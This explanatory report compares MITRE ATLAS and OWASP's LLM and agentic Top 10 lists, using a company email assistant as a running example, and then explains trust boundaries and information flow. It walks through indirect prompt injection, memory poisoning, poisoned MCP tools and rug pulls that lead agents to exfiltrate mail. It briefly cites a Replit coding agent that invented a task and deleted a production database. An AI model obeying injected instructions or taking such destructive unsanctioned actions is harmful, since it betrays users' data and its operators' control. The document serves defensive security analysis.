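| Predictive, generative and agentic AI | 41 | 16 |
| Agentic AI, alone or with generative AI | 44 | 7 |
| Predictive AI only | 8 | 3 |
| Enterprise and at least one kind of AI | 12 | 11 |

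More than half of the purely Enterprise entries are Realized, compared with about one in six of the entries specific to language models and agents. Attackers may be achieving their goals by ordinary means, or the newer attacks may be going unreported. The labels don't show which explanation is correct.

The field can still help a team decide what to look at first. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter on the ATLAS website that lets users separate emerging threats from mature ones. The bank could reasonably use the filter to study Manual Modification before White-Box Optimization. If the bank has time for only one, Manual Modification is the better choice because criminals already use it.

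Applying the same Realized-only filter to the email assistant would exclude indirect prompt injection, which ATLAS lists as only Demonstrated. The team would then miss the most obvious attack on a program that reads mail from strangers.

Some labels also look wrong. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, in which criminals use a cloned voice or face to deceive someone, as only Feasible. Yet in the same entry, MITRE states that adversaries have used deepfakes to impersonate executives and that companies have suffered significant losses, and it cites a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. MITRE added the entry only in April 2026, and the label may lag behind the text. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a technique is safe to ignore, but a reader who sees a Realized rating at least knows to look for the incident.

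### Growth since 2021

The ATLAS website launched in June 2021. MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) gives the first set of counts, and later update notes give two more.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |

By July 2026, ATLAS had sixteen tactics again. The July file has 143 techniques and sub-techniques up to AML.T0090, more than the 112 in the whole September 2025 release, and the numbering continues to at least AML.T0115. If there are few gaps among the later numbers, the file has about a hundred top-level techniques.

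Counts from secondary guides need more care. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 84 techniques for the November 2025 release and says the February 2026 release added more. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned guide, notes that its exact counts come mainly from Vectra rather than MITRE's change log. The figure of 84 techniques cited for February 2026 is therefore probably a few months out of date, as is the total of 140 entries based on it.

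Much of the recent growth concerns agents. Vectra AI says a collaboration with the security company Zenity added 14 agent-focused techniques to ATLAS. The July file has 14 entries created on 30 September 2025, seven techniques and seven sub-techniques, which suggests that Vectra AI's count includes both.

Several of these entries match arrows on the email assistant's diagram. An attacker can plant instructions in the assistant's saved notes (B7 and B8). ATLAS calls this AI Agent Context Poisoning, and it lets the attacker's influence outlast the conversation where it began. An attacker can also get the assistant to send confidential text to an outside address (B6), which ATLAS calls Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Other entries cover changes to an agent's configuration and passwords that its owners left in configuration files.

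MITRE added more agent entries in 2026. One from March covers attackers who waste an agent's budget, for instance by telling it to summarise the same text a thousand times. Another, added on 31 July, covers model files that include logic for building prompts. An attacker who alters that logic can insert hidden instructions into every request without changing the model's weights. NIST is also shifting its attack taxonomy towards agents, and NIST (2026) released a draft focused on them in November.

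ATLAS now has a new release every month. Cunningham and Dotter present the faster schedule as one result of Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. They credit the project with helping to develop or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. Because ATLAS changes so often, it helps to record which release a system was checked against. A team that checked its system in September 2025 would have found no entry for a poisoned agent tool, because MITRE only added that entry in January 2026.

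### Reading an attack as a chain

An ATLAS case study maps an attack to the catalogue step by step, showing how techniques that look minor on their own can add up to serious harm.

A real theft of email illustrates the idea. MITRE cites a report of a malicious tool connected with Postmark, an email service, that stole private data from people who had attached it to their agents. The tool used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The ATLAS entries divide the attack into three steps:

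1. **Initial Access.** The attacker offers a tool that people will want to add to their agents. The victim's own supply chain brings it in, and the attacker does not need to break through any defences.
2. **Execution.** The victim's agent calls the tool in the course of ordinary work, and the tool's hidden logic runs.
3. **Exfiltration.** The tool sends private data to the attacker as part of what looks like a legitimate action.

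MITRE rates the technique at each of these steps as Realized. The agent does what its user asked, and the harm comes from a component the user trusted. No step involves fooling or retraining a model.

MITRE has applied the same method to a group of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that a team mapped the incidents to ATLAS, drew the flow of the attacks and identified the "chokepoint techniques" the adversaries relied on. A control placed at a chokepoint could interrupt many attacks at once.

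Three attackers could target the email assistant in different ways to get the company's confidential mail. The first hides an instruction in a message to the mailbox. The second uses a message to plant an instruction in the assistant's notes, where it remains for a later session. The third persuades the company to install a poisoned mail tool. All three attacks end with the same technique, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.

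The company might therefore require an employee to approve every message to an outside address. This could catch the first two attacks if the employee reads what she approves. It might not stop the third, because a poisoned tool can change a message's destination after she approves it. Attacks that use the same technique may need different defences, so a team still has to trace each attack chain through its own system before relying on a single control.

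### How well the catalogue covers real threats

The July 2026 ATLAS file includes both Lateral Movement and Command and Control among its tactics, so it covers what intruders do after they get in. Older descriptions may suggest that it doesn't. The current entry for Command and Control dates from April 2024. Lateral Movement's entry dates from 27 October 2025, which explains why the September 2025 release had only fifteen tactics.

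Other complaints concern attacks carried out with AI. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports on a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic mapped to ATT&CK the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers who use AI dangerous.

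This finding is about ATT&CK, and mostly about threats from AI systems rather than threats to them. ATLAS also includes some threats from AI systems, with entries for deepfakes, phishing messages written by language models and attackers who obtain generative AI to help with their work. None requires the victim to own a model. A bank protecting its fraud classifier can set most of them aside, although its staff may still receive the phishing messages.

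In Anthropic's data, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor guide to an attacker's skill. Similarly, a system that matches many ATLAS entries is not necessarily more dangerous than one that matches few. Searching a company's technical blogs and poisoning its training data each count as one entry, although poisoning is the more serious threat.

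ATLAS isn't meant to cover accidents, but people sometimes try to fit them in. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* recommends a few entries to companies that use AI tools but don't build models. It calls AML.T0025 "Exfiltration via AI Model" and applies it to sensitive data that employees submit to AI tools. In the July file, AML.T0025 is "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" and covers adversaries who steal models or other information by conventional hacking. Akamai is right that companies should worry about an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot to save time, but she is not an adversary, so her mistake doesn't belong in an attack catalogue.

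MITRE can catalogue only what somebody has published or reported, and a bank that loses money because criminals fooled its model has little reason to publicise the details. The catalogue also depends on who contributes. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations for contributing to Secure AI, and five of them are banks. Their involvement should help anyone who runs a card-fraud classifier, but schools and two-person start-ups probably have fewer people to submit the attacks they see.

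The remaining objection is that ATLAS contains too much for any one team. *MITRE ATLAS*, a page of notes on a personal site, argues that the catalogue is "heavily anchored" in traditional attacks such as poisoning and model inversion. Many of these are out of scope for a company that only calls somebody else's language model, and the catalogue can feel overwhelming. The claim about traditional attacks is now badly out of date. Of the 143 entries up to AML.T0090, 44 apply only to agents or to generative and agentic systems, while 8 apply only to predictive models.

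Suppose two teams filter ATLAS by keeping every entry that lists Enterprise or their own kind of AI under platforms. A bank with a predictive model would keep 99 of the 143 entries, and a company with an email assistant would keep 135.

The company's list still includes Training Data Poisoning, because that entry applies to agentic AI whether or not the owner trains a model. The bank's list includes Invert AI Model, although the bank's merchants never see the confidence scores that MITRE says the attack exploits. The platforms field records what kind of model a system has, but not which outsiders supply the training data, what the model's answers reveal or which firm runs the computers.

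## How application-security lists differ from attack catalogues

A company that cannot discuss 135 ATLAS entries can start with a shorter risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Each OWASP list ranks the ten most serious security problems in one class of software. The original list covers web applications, and OWASP has since added one for applications built on language models and one for agents. Their entries are usually a different kind of thing from ATLAS techniques, so the lists can't serve as a summary of ATLAS.

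### How OWASP compiles the web list

OWASP builds the web list from weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also maintains and which numbers each kind of weakness. A separate scheme, CVE, numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products. "Cash box not fixed to the table" would be a CWE entry, and the loose box at one farm would be a CVE record.

The eighth and current edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* dates from 2025. Twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones contributed test results for more than 2.8 million applications. For each weakness, OWASP asked how many applications the contributors had tested and how many had the weakness at least once. OWASP counts an application with 4,000 instances the same as one with four, because automated tools report every instance while human testers tend to report a repeated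 flaw once.

OWASP then spent several months sorting the weaknesses into categories, and each entry in the list is one such category. Injection contains 38 weaknesses, while Software Supply Chain Failures contains only five. Together the ten categories cover 248 of the 968 entries in the CWE dictionary. OWASP prefers categories to single weaknesses partly because one flaw can have several CWE numbers, and different testers choose different ones.

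The ranking also accounts for how easy the weaknesses are to exploit and how much damage they do, which OWASP estimates from the severity scores of CVE records. A more common category can therefore rank below a less common one. On average, 3.80% of the tested applications had a weakness from Cryptographic Failures, which ranks fourth, while 3.73% had one from Broken Access Control, which ranks first.

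Test data determines eight of the ten categories, and a survey of practitioners determines the other two. The survey had 221 respondents, according to an expert quoted in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. OWASP uses the survey because test data describes the past. It can take years to turn a newly discovered weakness into a test that runs reliably on thousands of applications, and some weaknesses may never be testable this way. Survey respondents voted overwhelmingly for supply chain failures as a top concern. That category has the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. OWASP thinks the count is low because these failures are hard to test for, and it later makes a similar argument about prompt injection.

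OWASP originally meant the web list as a set of vulnerabilities to fix immediately, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review by a security company. OWASP now describes it mainly as an awareness document. NVISO also observes that the categories have become broader and less concrete, and half of them now cover more than 30 weaknesses each. The "injection" category covers 38, so a developer who learns that her application has an injection problem still has to find out which weakness it is.

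### The lists for language models and agents

OWASP (2026) published the latest Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications on 3 August. OWASP (2025) developed the Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 experts and published it on 9 December 2025, although its title includes the year 2026.

| Place | LLM applications | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
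| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Unexpected Code Execution |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Cascading Failures |
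| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Rogue Agents |

Excessive Agency means that the model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Unbounded Consumption covers requests that run up huge bills or overload the service. Hidden Context Exposure is the leaking of system prompts, tool descriptions and other text that users are not supposed to see. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concern the lists of numbers that retrieval relies on. Improper Output Handling means that a program uses the model's output without checking it.

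Secondary reports differ on the order of the LLM list. The order above comes from SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with OWASP, and matches Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. TechFeed, a Japanese site, gives a different order after third place and puts Unbounded Consumption last.

Identifiers also cause confusion because each one contains the entry's rank. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so a security report that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous. ATLAS identifiers avoid this problem because they contain no rank.

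*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. The agentic list treats it as an actor that has tools, carries memory between sessions and can cause effects elsewhere. The email assistant is both, so its owners need both lists.

The lists are less useful to the bank. The web list covers the programming interface through which merchants submit payments, and the LLM list has an entry on poisoning, though OWASP wrote it for a different kind of model. A merchant who gets fraud approved by splitting a purchase doesn't exploit a coding error or send a prompt. This attack has no obvious place in any of the three lists, but ATLAS has an entry for it.

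### Five points of comparison

| Point | OWASP lists | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of entry | A risk, or a group of weaknesses | Something an adversary does |
| Selection | The ten most serious | Everything with enough evidence |
| Order | Rank | Stage of an attack |
| Evidence | How often and how badly things go wrong, plus expert judgement | Whether anybody has done it, and in what setting |
| Intended user | Mainly developers | Mainly defenders and testers |

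Whether an entry describes a weakness or an attack affects how a reader can use it. Suppose the email assistant's program displays the model's answers as web pages without checking them for hidden code. A developer who reads about Improper Output Handling can fix this without knowing who might exploit it or why. A defender who monitors the company's outgoing mail will find the ATLAS entry on exfiltration through an agent's tools more useful, because it describes behaviour that might show up in her logs.

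OWASP's lists always have ten places, so an entry can fall without becoming less dangerous. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth in 2026, the largest drop in the LLM list, because other problems had become more urgent. But according to Invicti, OWASP widened the entry to cover programs that automatically fetch images or other files mentioned in a model's output, since an attacker can use the request to send data out. ATLAS has no fixed length, so MITRE can add a technique without demoting or removing another.

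The two kinds of list also differ in what their evidence shows. One well-documented incident is enough for a Realized label in ATLAS, and further incidents don't change it, so the bank can't use the label to judge how common an attack is. In the web list's data, a weakness that occurred in one application out of 2.8 million would hardly register, so a Top 10 is a poor place to look for a rare attack that could ruin the bank.

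Intended users are the least clear-cut difference. OWASP recommends the LLM list to security teams and their chiefs as well as developers and software architects, and the agentic list to "builders, defenders, and decision-makers".

### Attacks in the lists, and risks without attackers

"Risk list" and "attack catalogue" are useful labels, but OWASP's lists mix different kinds of entry. Prompt Injection, Data and Model Poisoning, and Agent Goal Hijack are attacks. Excessive Agency is a design flaw, much closer to a CWE entry. Sensitive Information Disclosure is a consequence that could follow from either an attack or a design flaw.

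To avoid this mixture, the web list favours root causes, such as a cryptographic failure, over symptoms, such as the exposure of sensitive data, because root causes are easier to turn into advice. By this distinction, the second entry in the LLM list is a symptom.

Misinformation, an entry on the LLM list, does not require an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the entry as output that is wrong or misleading but credible enough to influence a person or an automated process. For example, if the email assistant misreads a calendar and promises a supplier the wrong delivery date, the company may lose money. The LLM list would cover this mistake, but ATLAS would not.

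Some entries cover both attacks and accidents. In one scenario in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the corresponding entry in the previous edition, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction uses a language model to help with his application, and the instruction affects the model. The applicant is not attacking anybody, and the company is only trying to screen its candidates.

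The Rogue Agents entry is similar. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the agentic list's leaders, defines it in terms of compromised or malicious agents in his presentation *Agentic Security*. His example is a coding agent from the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. He mentions no outside attacker.

A team that works only from ATLAS could miss failures like these. It will find them if it uses the application-security lists instead, but it then needs to check whether each problem requires an adversary. Limiting the assistant's permissions helps against both mistakes and attacks, while a filter for malicious messages won't catch an accidental error in a calendar.

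### One attack in four classifications

The supplier's message that tells the email assistant to forward confidential mail reaches the model through B2, B3 and B4, and the stolen mail leaves through B6. In another version of the attack, the program first saves the instruction as a note (B7), and the theft happens in a later session.

The lists, ATLAS and CWE all cover parts of this attack. A reasonable reading of their definitions gives the following result.

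| Part of the attack | LLM list | Agentic list | ATLAS | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the supplier's text | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | CWE-1427, perhaps with another weakness |
| The instruction persists in the notes | Prompt Injection | Memory and Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Depends on how the program checks notes |
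| The program sends the mail | Excessive Agency; Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Depends on which permission check is missing |

A similar case supports the agentic column. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, places EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, under Agent Goal Hijack. Sotiropoulos describes a variant in which an employee asks for a summary of an email thread. A hidden instruction in the thread makes the assistant send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider, without the employee having to click on anything.

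MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes software that builds prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing the developer's directions from the data. MITRE classes this as a special case of command injection, CWE-77. In the entry's example, a chatbot explains the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second entry's number. The program could prevent this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. The email assistant can't use such a strict check because it has to accept ordinary prose from strangers.

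CWE-1427 may not cover the supplier's message, even though MITRE's description includes data from outside sources such as Wikipedia. MITRE notes in the same entry that indirect prompt injection may need a different CWE number if the root cause is that the program trusted a source it shouldn't have. Two careful analysts could therefore label the same flaw differently and both cite MITRE.

These mappings are many-to-many. The supplier's attack matches at least three entries in the LLM list, and that list's Prompt Injection entry covers both direct and indirect attacks, which ATLAS separates. CWE-1427 can also be part of a chain of weaknesses. MITRE cites a library that used a language model to write database queries. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the library run arbitrary code, which is a separate weakness, CWE-94.

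OWASP has tried to make the connections easier to follow. Invicti reports that an appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps the ten entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, and gives the version of each. MITRE's own links are still incomplete. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in its D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, links CWE-1427 to no attack technique or defence.

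A mapping can help a team find related advice, but it can't show that the team has covered everything in the other framework. If the company marks Prompt Injection as "done" because it has installed a filter on incoming mail, the mapping to ATLAS doesn't show that the filter also checks old notes.

### A threat with no single counterpart

Some threats are hard to classify even with the closest existing list. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) catalogue 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools. They identified what an adversary could control in each part of the protocol, compared the results with existing frameworks, and kept only the threats that someone had demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use.

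Shen and colleagues give the example of MCP-16, the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after users have reviewed and accepted it. Suppose the company tests a mail tool in March and finds it harmless. In June the tool's maker adds an instruction to the description that the model reads, telling it to send a copy of every message to an extra address. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities fits because the tool came from a supplier. Agent Goal Hijack fits because the new text redirects the agent, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation fits because the agent uses its permitted tools to do harm. Shen and colleagues argue that this lack of a precise match makes the agentic list less useful to engineers.

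The specific name suggests a specific defence. A company worried about rug pulls can record exactly what it approved and refuse to run the tool if anything changes. A company worried about "supply chain" risk might only have reviewed the tool more carefully in March, and it would have found nothing.

However, a threat with three counterparts in the OWASP list hasn't been overlooked. OWASP designed the list to identify ten broad risks, and any list that short will divide some threats between entries. Shen and colleagues also had a new taxonomy to justify, and their coverage comparison of four frameworks omits ATLAS. ATLAS already had an entry for poisoned agent tools when they published in March 2026. Their example is good evidence against relying on a Top 10 for detailed design work, but it doesn't show that every existing catalogue has the same gap.

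### Why prompt injection stays first

OWASP did not systematically check its 2025 LLM list against incidents. For the 2026 list, Invicti reports, it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, OWASP reasoned that a quarter is enough to move an entry when opinion and evidence differ widely, but not enough for imperfect data to reshape the whole list.

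Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency ranked similarly in the vote and the incident data. The largest disagreement was over Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". It says security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean examples reach public databases and the count understates the danger. Invicti goes further and concludes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working".

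The defence effect may explain the low count, but the ranking formula can keep prompt injection first even without that effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that voters and incident data each give a risk a score from 0 to 10. A risk with 10 from the voters and 0 from the data gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. Another risk with 10 from the data would need more than about 6.7 from the voters to overtake it. Any risk that voters scored far enough above the others would therefore stay first, whatever the reason for its missing incidents.

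The defence effect also fits the web list poorly. Developers have long fought SQL injection and similar flaws, and NVISO says modern frameworks prevent them so well that a developer almost has to make an extra effort to introduce one. Yet OWASP reports that Injection has more CVE records than any other category in the web list. Strong defences evidently don't always keep a problem out of the public databases, partly because people who take a problem seriously also look for it. Prompt injection may be different, but because of how it is reported rather than how well the defences work, since a company that finds its own assistant vulnerable can change it without telling anyone.

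### Suppression or rarity

The number of recorded incidents is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the share of those successes that somebody records. Very different situations can therefore produce the same number.

| Situation | Attempts | Successes | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 10 (10% of successes) |
| Rare attacks | 200 | 100 (50%) | 10 (10% of successes) |
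| Poor records | 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 10 (0.2% of successes) |

OWASP's explanation is that defences are strong. A sceptic might say that attacks are rare. If the explanation is instead poor records, attacks on companies are succeeding without being counted, and Invicti's reassurance is badly wrong.

There are good reasons to distrust the records. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products, so a single company's badly designed assistant may never appear in one. The labels are also sparse. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists only 19 vulnerabilities with that number. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists 17, one of which concerns the order in which a building-control program loads its files. That record probably belongs under CWE-427, a weakness in how programs search for files, and the extra digit seems to be a typing error.

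Some prompt injection cases may also be in the data under another category. Shen and colleagues describe an attack through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which a malicious file in a public repository led an assistant to use a second tool and send out data from private repositories. They cite it as evidence of indirect prompt injection, among other threats. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list what appears to be the same case under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. If OWASP gave each incident only one label, a theft that began with an injected instruction could easily be counted under supply chain or disclosure rather than prompt injection.

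OWASP could test this last possibility by having two people independently relabel a sample of the 6,639 incidents it already has, recording cause and consequence separately. If prompt injection caused many incidents filed under other entries, that would explain much of the puzzle.

Researchers need to count attempted attacks, including failed ones, to tell whether attacks are rare or defences are stopping them. Companies that run assistants could report how many incoming messages contain instructions aimed at the model and how many of those instructions the model follows. These counts would leave out attempts that filters miss, so researchers could also set up decoy assistants with ordinary-looking mailboxes, false secrets and no defences. Attackers should often steal the decoys' secrets if attacks are common and defences normally stop them, but should leave most decoys untouched if attacks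 are rare.

A decoy can't show whether defences are strong or records are poor, because attackers would be active in both cases. To tell the two apart, companies could put marked false documents in the mailboxes of real, defended assistants and watch for them elsewhere. If the documents turned up outside with no incident on file, that would suggest poor records. Penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system, wouldn't settle the question because they measure how often an attack succeeds, not how often criminals try it.

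Researchers could also test OWASP's argument more easily by comparing attacks through different channels. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If defences explain the low count for text, successful attacks should be relatively more common through these other channels, at least once attackers have learned to use them. Companies with weak defences should also suffer more incidents than similar companies with strong ones.

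Until somebody collects such data, the low count is weak evidence in either direction. Ranking prompt injection first is still defensible if OWASP means to rank the danger to a developer who has not yet built any defences. A new email assistant starts with no defences, and one message with a successful injection could expose a whole mailbox. OWASP's own incident data gives little support for first place if the list is meant to rank the harm that prompt injection currently causes.

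OWASP's practical advice, which depends less on the count, is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Requiring an employee to approve the assistant's outgoing mail would be one such limit. OWASP says the danger exists wherever a model "reads untrusted input". The company still has to work out which of its nine flows carry such input, since neither a rank nor a CWE number identifies them.

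## What a trust boundary is

Analysts mark trust boundaries on the data-flow diagram to find the flows that carry untrusted input. Threat Modeling Connect's *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?* reports an industry survey for 2024–2025 in which 72% of organisations used trust boundaries. However, people disagree about what the term means. The most popular definition in the survey, with 64%, was a group of things that share the same level of trust. One practitioner objected in the discussion that a boundary is the border between two such groups.

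*Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, looks for the term's origin in older textbooks. The first edition of *Writing Secure Code* doesn't mention trust boundaries, but the second, from 2003, defines them. A 2004 textbook preferred "privilege boundaries". *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the same blog, explains that Shostack dropped the word "trust" from the new edition of his own book because some learners got stuck on its meaning.

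### Privilege, control and checking

Some definitions depend on privilege, meaning what each part of a system is allowed to do. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, places a boundary wherever the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Teams that follow an older OWASP guide similarly list the access rights an application grants to outsiders and highlight the "privilege boundaries" on their diagrams.

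Other analysts place the boundary where control passes from one party to another. ISACA's *Threat Modeling Revisited* describes a financial institution that sets a boundary between its fraud-detection server and the cloud company that hosts it. The University of Minnesota's *Extra Notes on Drawing Data-Flow Diagrams* (2023) allows both technical and organisational reasons for a boundary. Microsoft uses the broad phrase "different levels of trust", and its examples range from the public internet to separate areas of one computer's memory.

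*CWE-501*, the entry for "trust boundary violation" in MITRE's list of weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program that separates untrusted data from trusted data. Data crosses safely when the program validates it. A violation occurs when a program mixes both kinds in one data structure, so that programmers lose track of what they have checked. In MITRE's example, a website saves a visitor's username in the session record before it confirms that the visitor has logged in. Another programmer could later take any name in that record as proof of a login.

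GitHub's *Trust boundary violation*, which documents an automated test for the same weakness, defines a violation more broadly, as any passing of a value from a less trusted context to a more trusted one. Taken literally, this definition would make every order on a shopping site a violation.

These approaches can put the trust boundary in different places. Suppose the farmer with the roadside stall starts selling eggs through a website. If he rents the server, someone else controls the machine. If he runs the website and a backup program on his own computer, and only the backup program can read every file, the two programs have different privileges even though he controls both. If the website's program checks each order partway through its work, MITRE's boundary falls inside a single process.

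### An exact definition

The most useful definition for a data-flow diagram is the broad one given earlier with the diagram's other elements, which places a trust boundary wherever either control or trust differs. This definition deliberately doesn't require anyone to check the data at the boundary. If it did, the diagram would omit the places where untrusted data enters unchecked, which are the ones the team most needs to see.

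To make this exact, give each part v of the diagram a trust level t(v), where a higher number means more trust, and a controlling party c(v). A flow from u to v crosses a trust boundary when

t(u) ≠ t(v) or c(u) ≠ c(v).

Such a flow is called a **crossing flow**. The security company Trail of Bits (2025) bases its analysis on these flows, and each of its threat scenarios covers a single connection across a boundary.

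The system's owners use their judgement to choose the levels. In *Trust Boundaries in Software Systems*, Regehr suggests asking what would happen if a piece of code or data became "horribly malicious", how likely that is, and whether the owners can and want to defend against it. He thinks it reasonable to accept the risk of a malicious operating system but not of a malicious image file from a random website.

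The definition omits how serious a boundary is and what the trust is for. Leviathan Security's *The Calculus of Threat Modeling* estimates the severity of a threat as the difference in privilege multiplied by the complexity of the interface, since complicated interfaces are easier to attack. Trust also depends on its purpose, which a single number can't express. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, calls boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram and points out that you might trust your dentist with your teeth but not with your car's spark plugs.

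### How distrust spreads

Crossing flows are only where untrusted data enters. A program may combine the data with something else and pass the result on, so the data needs a level of its own. Data from an external entity starts at that entity's level. When a process p computes an output from several inputs, the level i of the output is

i(output) = min(t(p), i(input 1), …, i(input n)).

The formula means that a process's output is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. It includes the process's own trust level because a bad program can corrupt good data. Data has **outsider influence** if a less trusted party supplied it or supplied something used to compute it.

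An input can influence a program's output even if no part of it appears there. If a program sends a reminder written by the farmer only when a customer's message contains the word "urgent", the customer has influenced the reminder. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a design for protecting language model agents, therefore tracks influence through a program's decisions as well as through the data it copies.

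The rule belongs to the study of information flow, which dates from the 1970s. Girrens and Wang credit Biba with the principle that data of low integrity should not influence actions that require higher integrity. They credit Bell and LaPadula with the corresponding principle for secrecy, that sensitive data should not reach anyone without the authority to receive it. *PerMIT* (2026) describes integrity as the mirror image of secrecy. If a higher number s means more secret, an output is at least as secret as its most secret input:

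s(output) = max(s(input 1), …, s(input n)).

A data flow is safe only if its recipient is allowed to see data at that level of sensitivity. Integrity matters mostly for incoming data, and secrecy for outgoing data. Microsoft gives the example of rules that forbid health information from leaving a boundary, in which case the right response may be to block the flow altogether.

### Endorsement

**Endorsement** is a check strong enough to justify treating data that outsiders have influenced as trusted. Without a way to raise the trust level of data, a shop could never act on a customer's order.

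*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for programs that use language models. The language includes an endorsement step that changes the data's label but not its value, so a harmful value stays harmful if the program endorses it by mistake. Endorsement can't make a secret less secret. It also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the step would run, so an attacker can't arrange for their own data to be endorsed.

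An endorsement should also have a limited purpose. Shostack observes that a program may validate data as a well-formed network packet or email command without making it trustworthy in general. PerMIT, a design for agents that keep memories, likewise limits a user's approval of a value to its use with one particular tool. The approval doesn't guarantee that the value will be safe in combination with other values.

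### A three-part example

On the farmer's website, the customer has trust level 0. The order program and the order book, which the farmer controls, have level 1.

| Flow | From | To | What it carries | Crosses a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Customer | Order program | Number of boxes and a delivery note | Yes |
| T2 | Order program | Order book | The order and its price | No |
| T3 | Order book | Order program | Addresses for this week's deliveries | No |
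| T4 | Order program | Customer | Price and delivery day | Yes |

Eggs cost £3 a box. A customer deliberately orders −5 boxes, and the program calculates a price of −£15. The £3 has level 1, but the number of boxes has level 0, so the price has level min(1, 1, 0) = 0. T2 crosses no boundary, yet it carries data that an outsider has influenced into the order book, which now shows that the farmer owes the customer £15.

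The farmer can fix this by accepting only whole numbers from 1 to 20. The check endorses the quantity for calculating a price, so the price has level 1 and is between £3 and £60. It doesn't show that the customer will pay. It also doesn't cover the delivery note, which stays at level 0, so the order book should keep the note apart from the fields the program has checked.

Now let customers' addresses have secrecy 1, while a customer may see only data of secrecy 0 about other people. The program uses all the addresses from T3 to plan its route and choose a delivery day. The secrecy rule gives the day secrecy max(0, 1) = 1, so the program may not send it through T4. This is too strict, since "Thursday" reveals almost nothing. The farmer can make an exception, called **declassification**, for the day alone. The program still may not send "Thursday, straight after 14 Mill Lane", because that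 reveals another customer's address.

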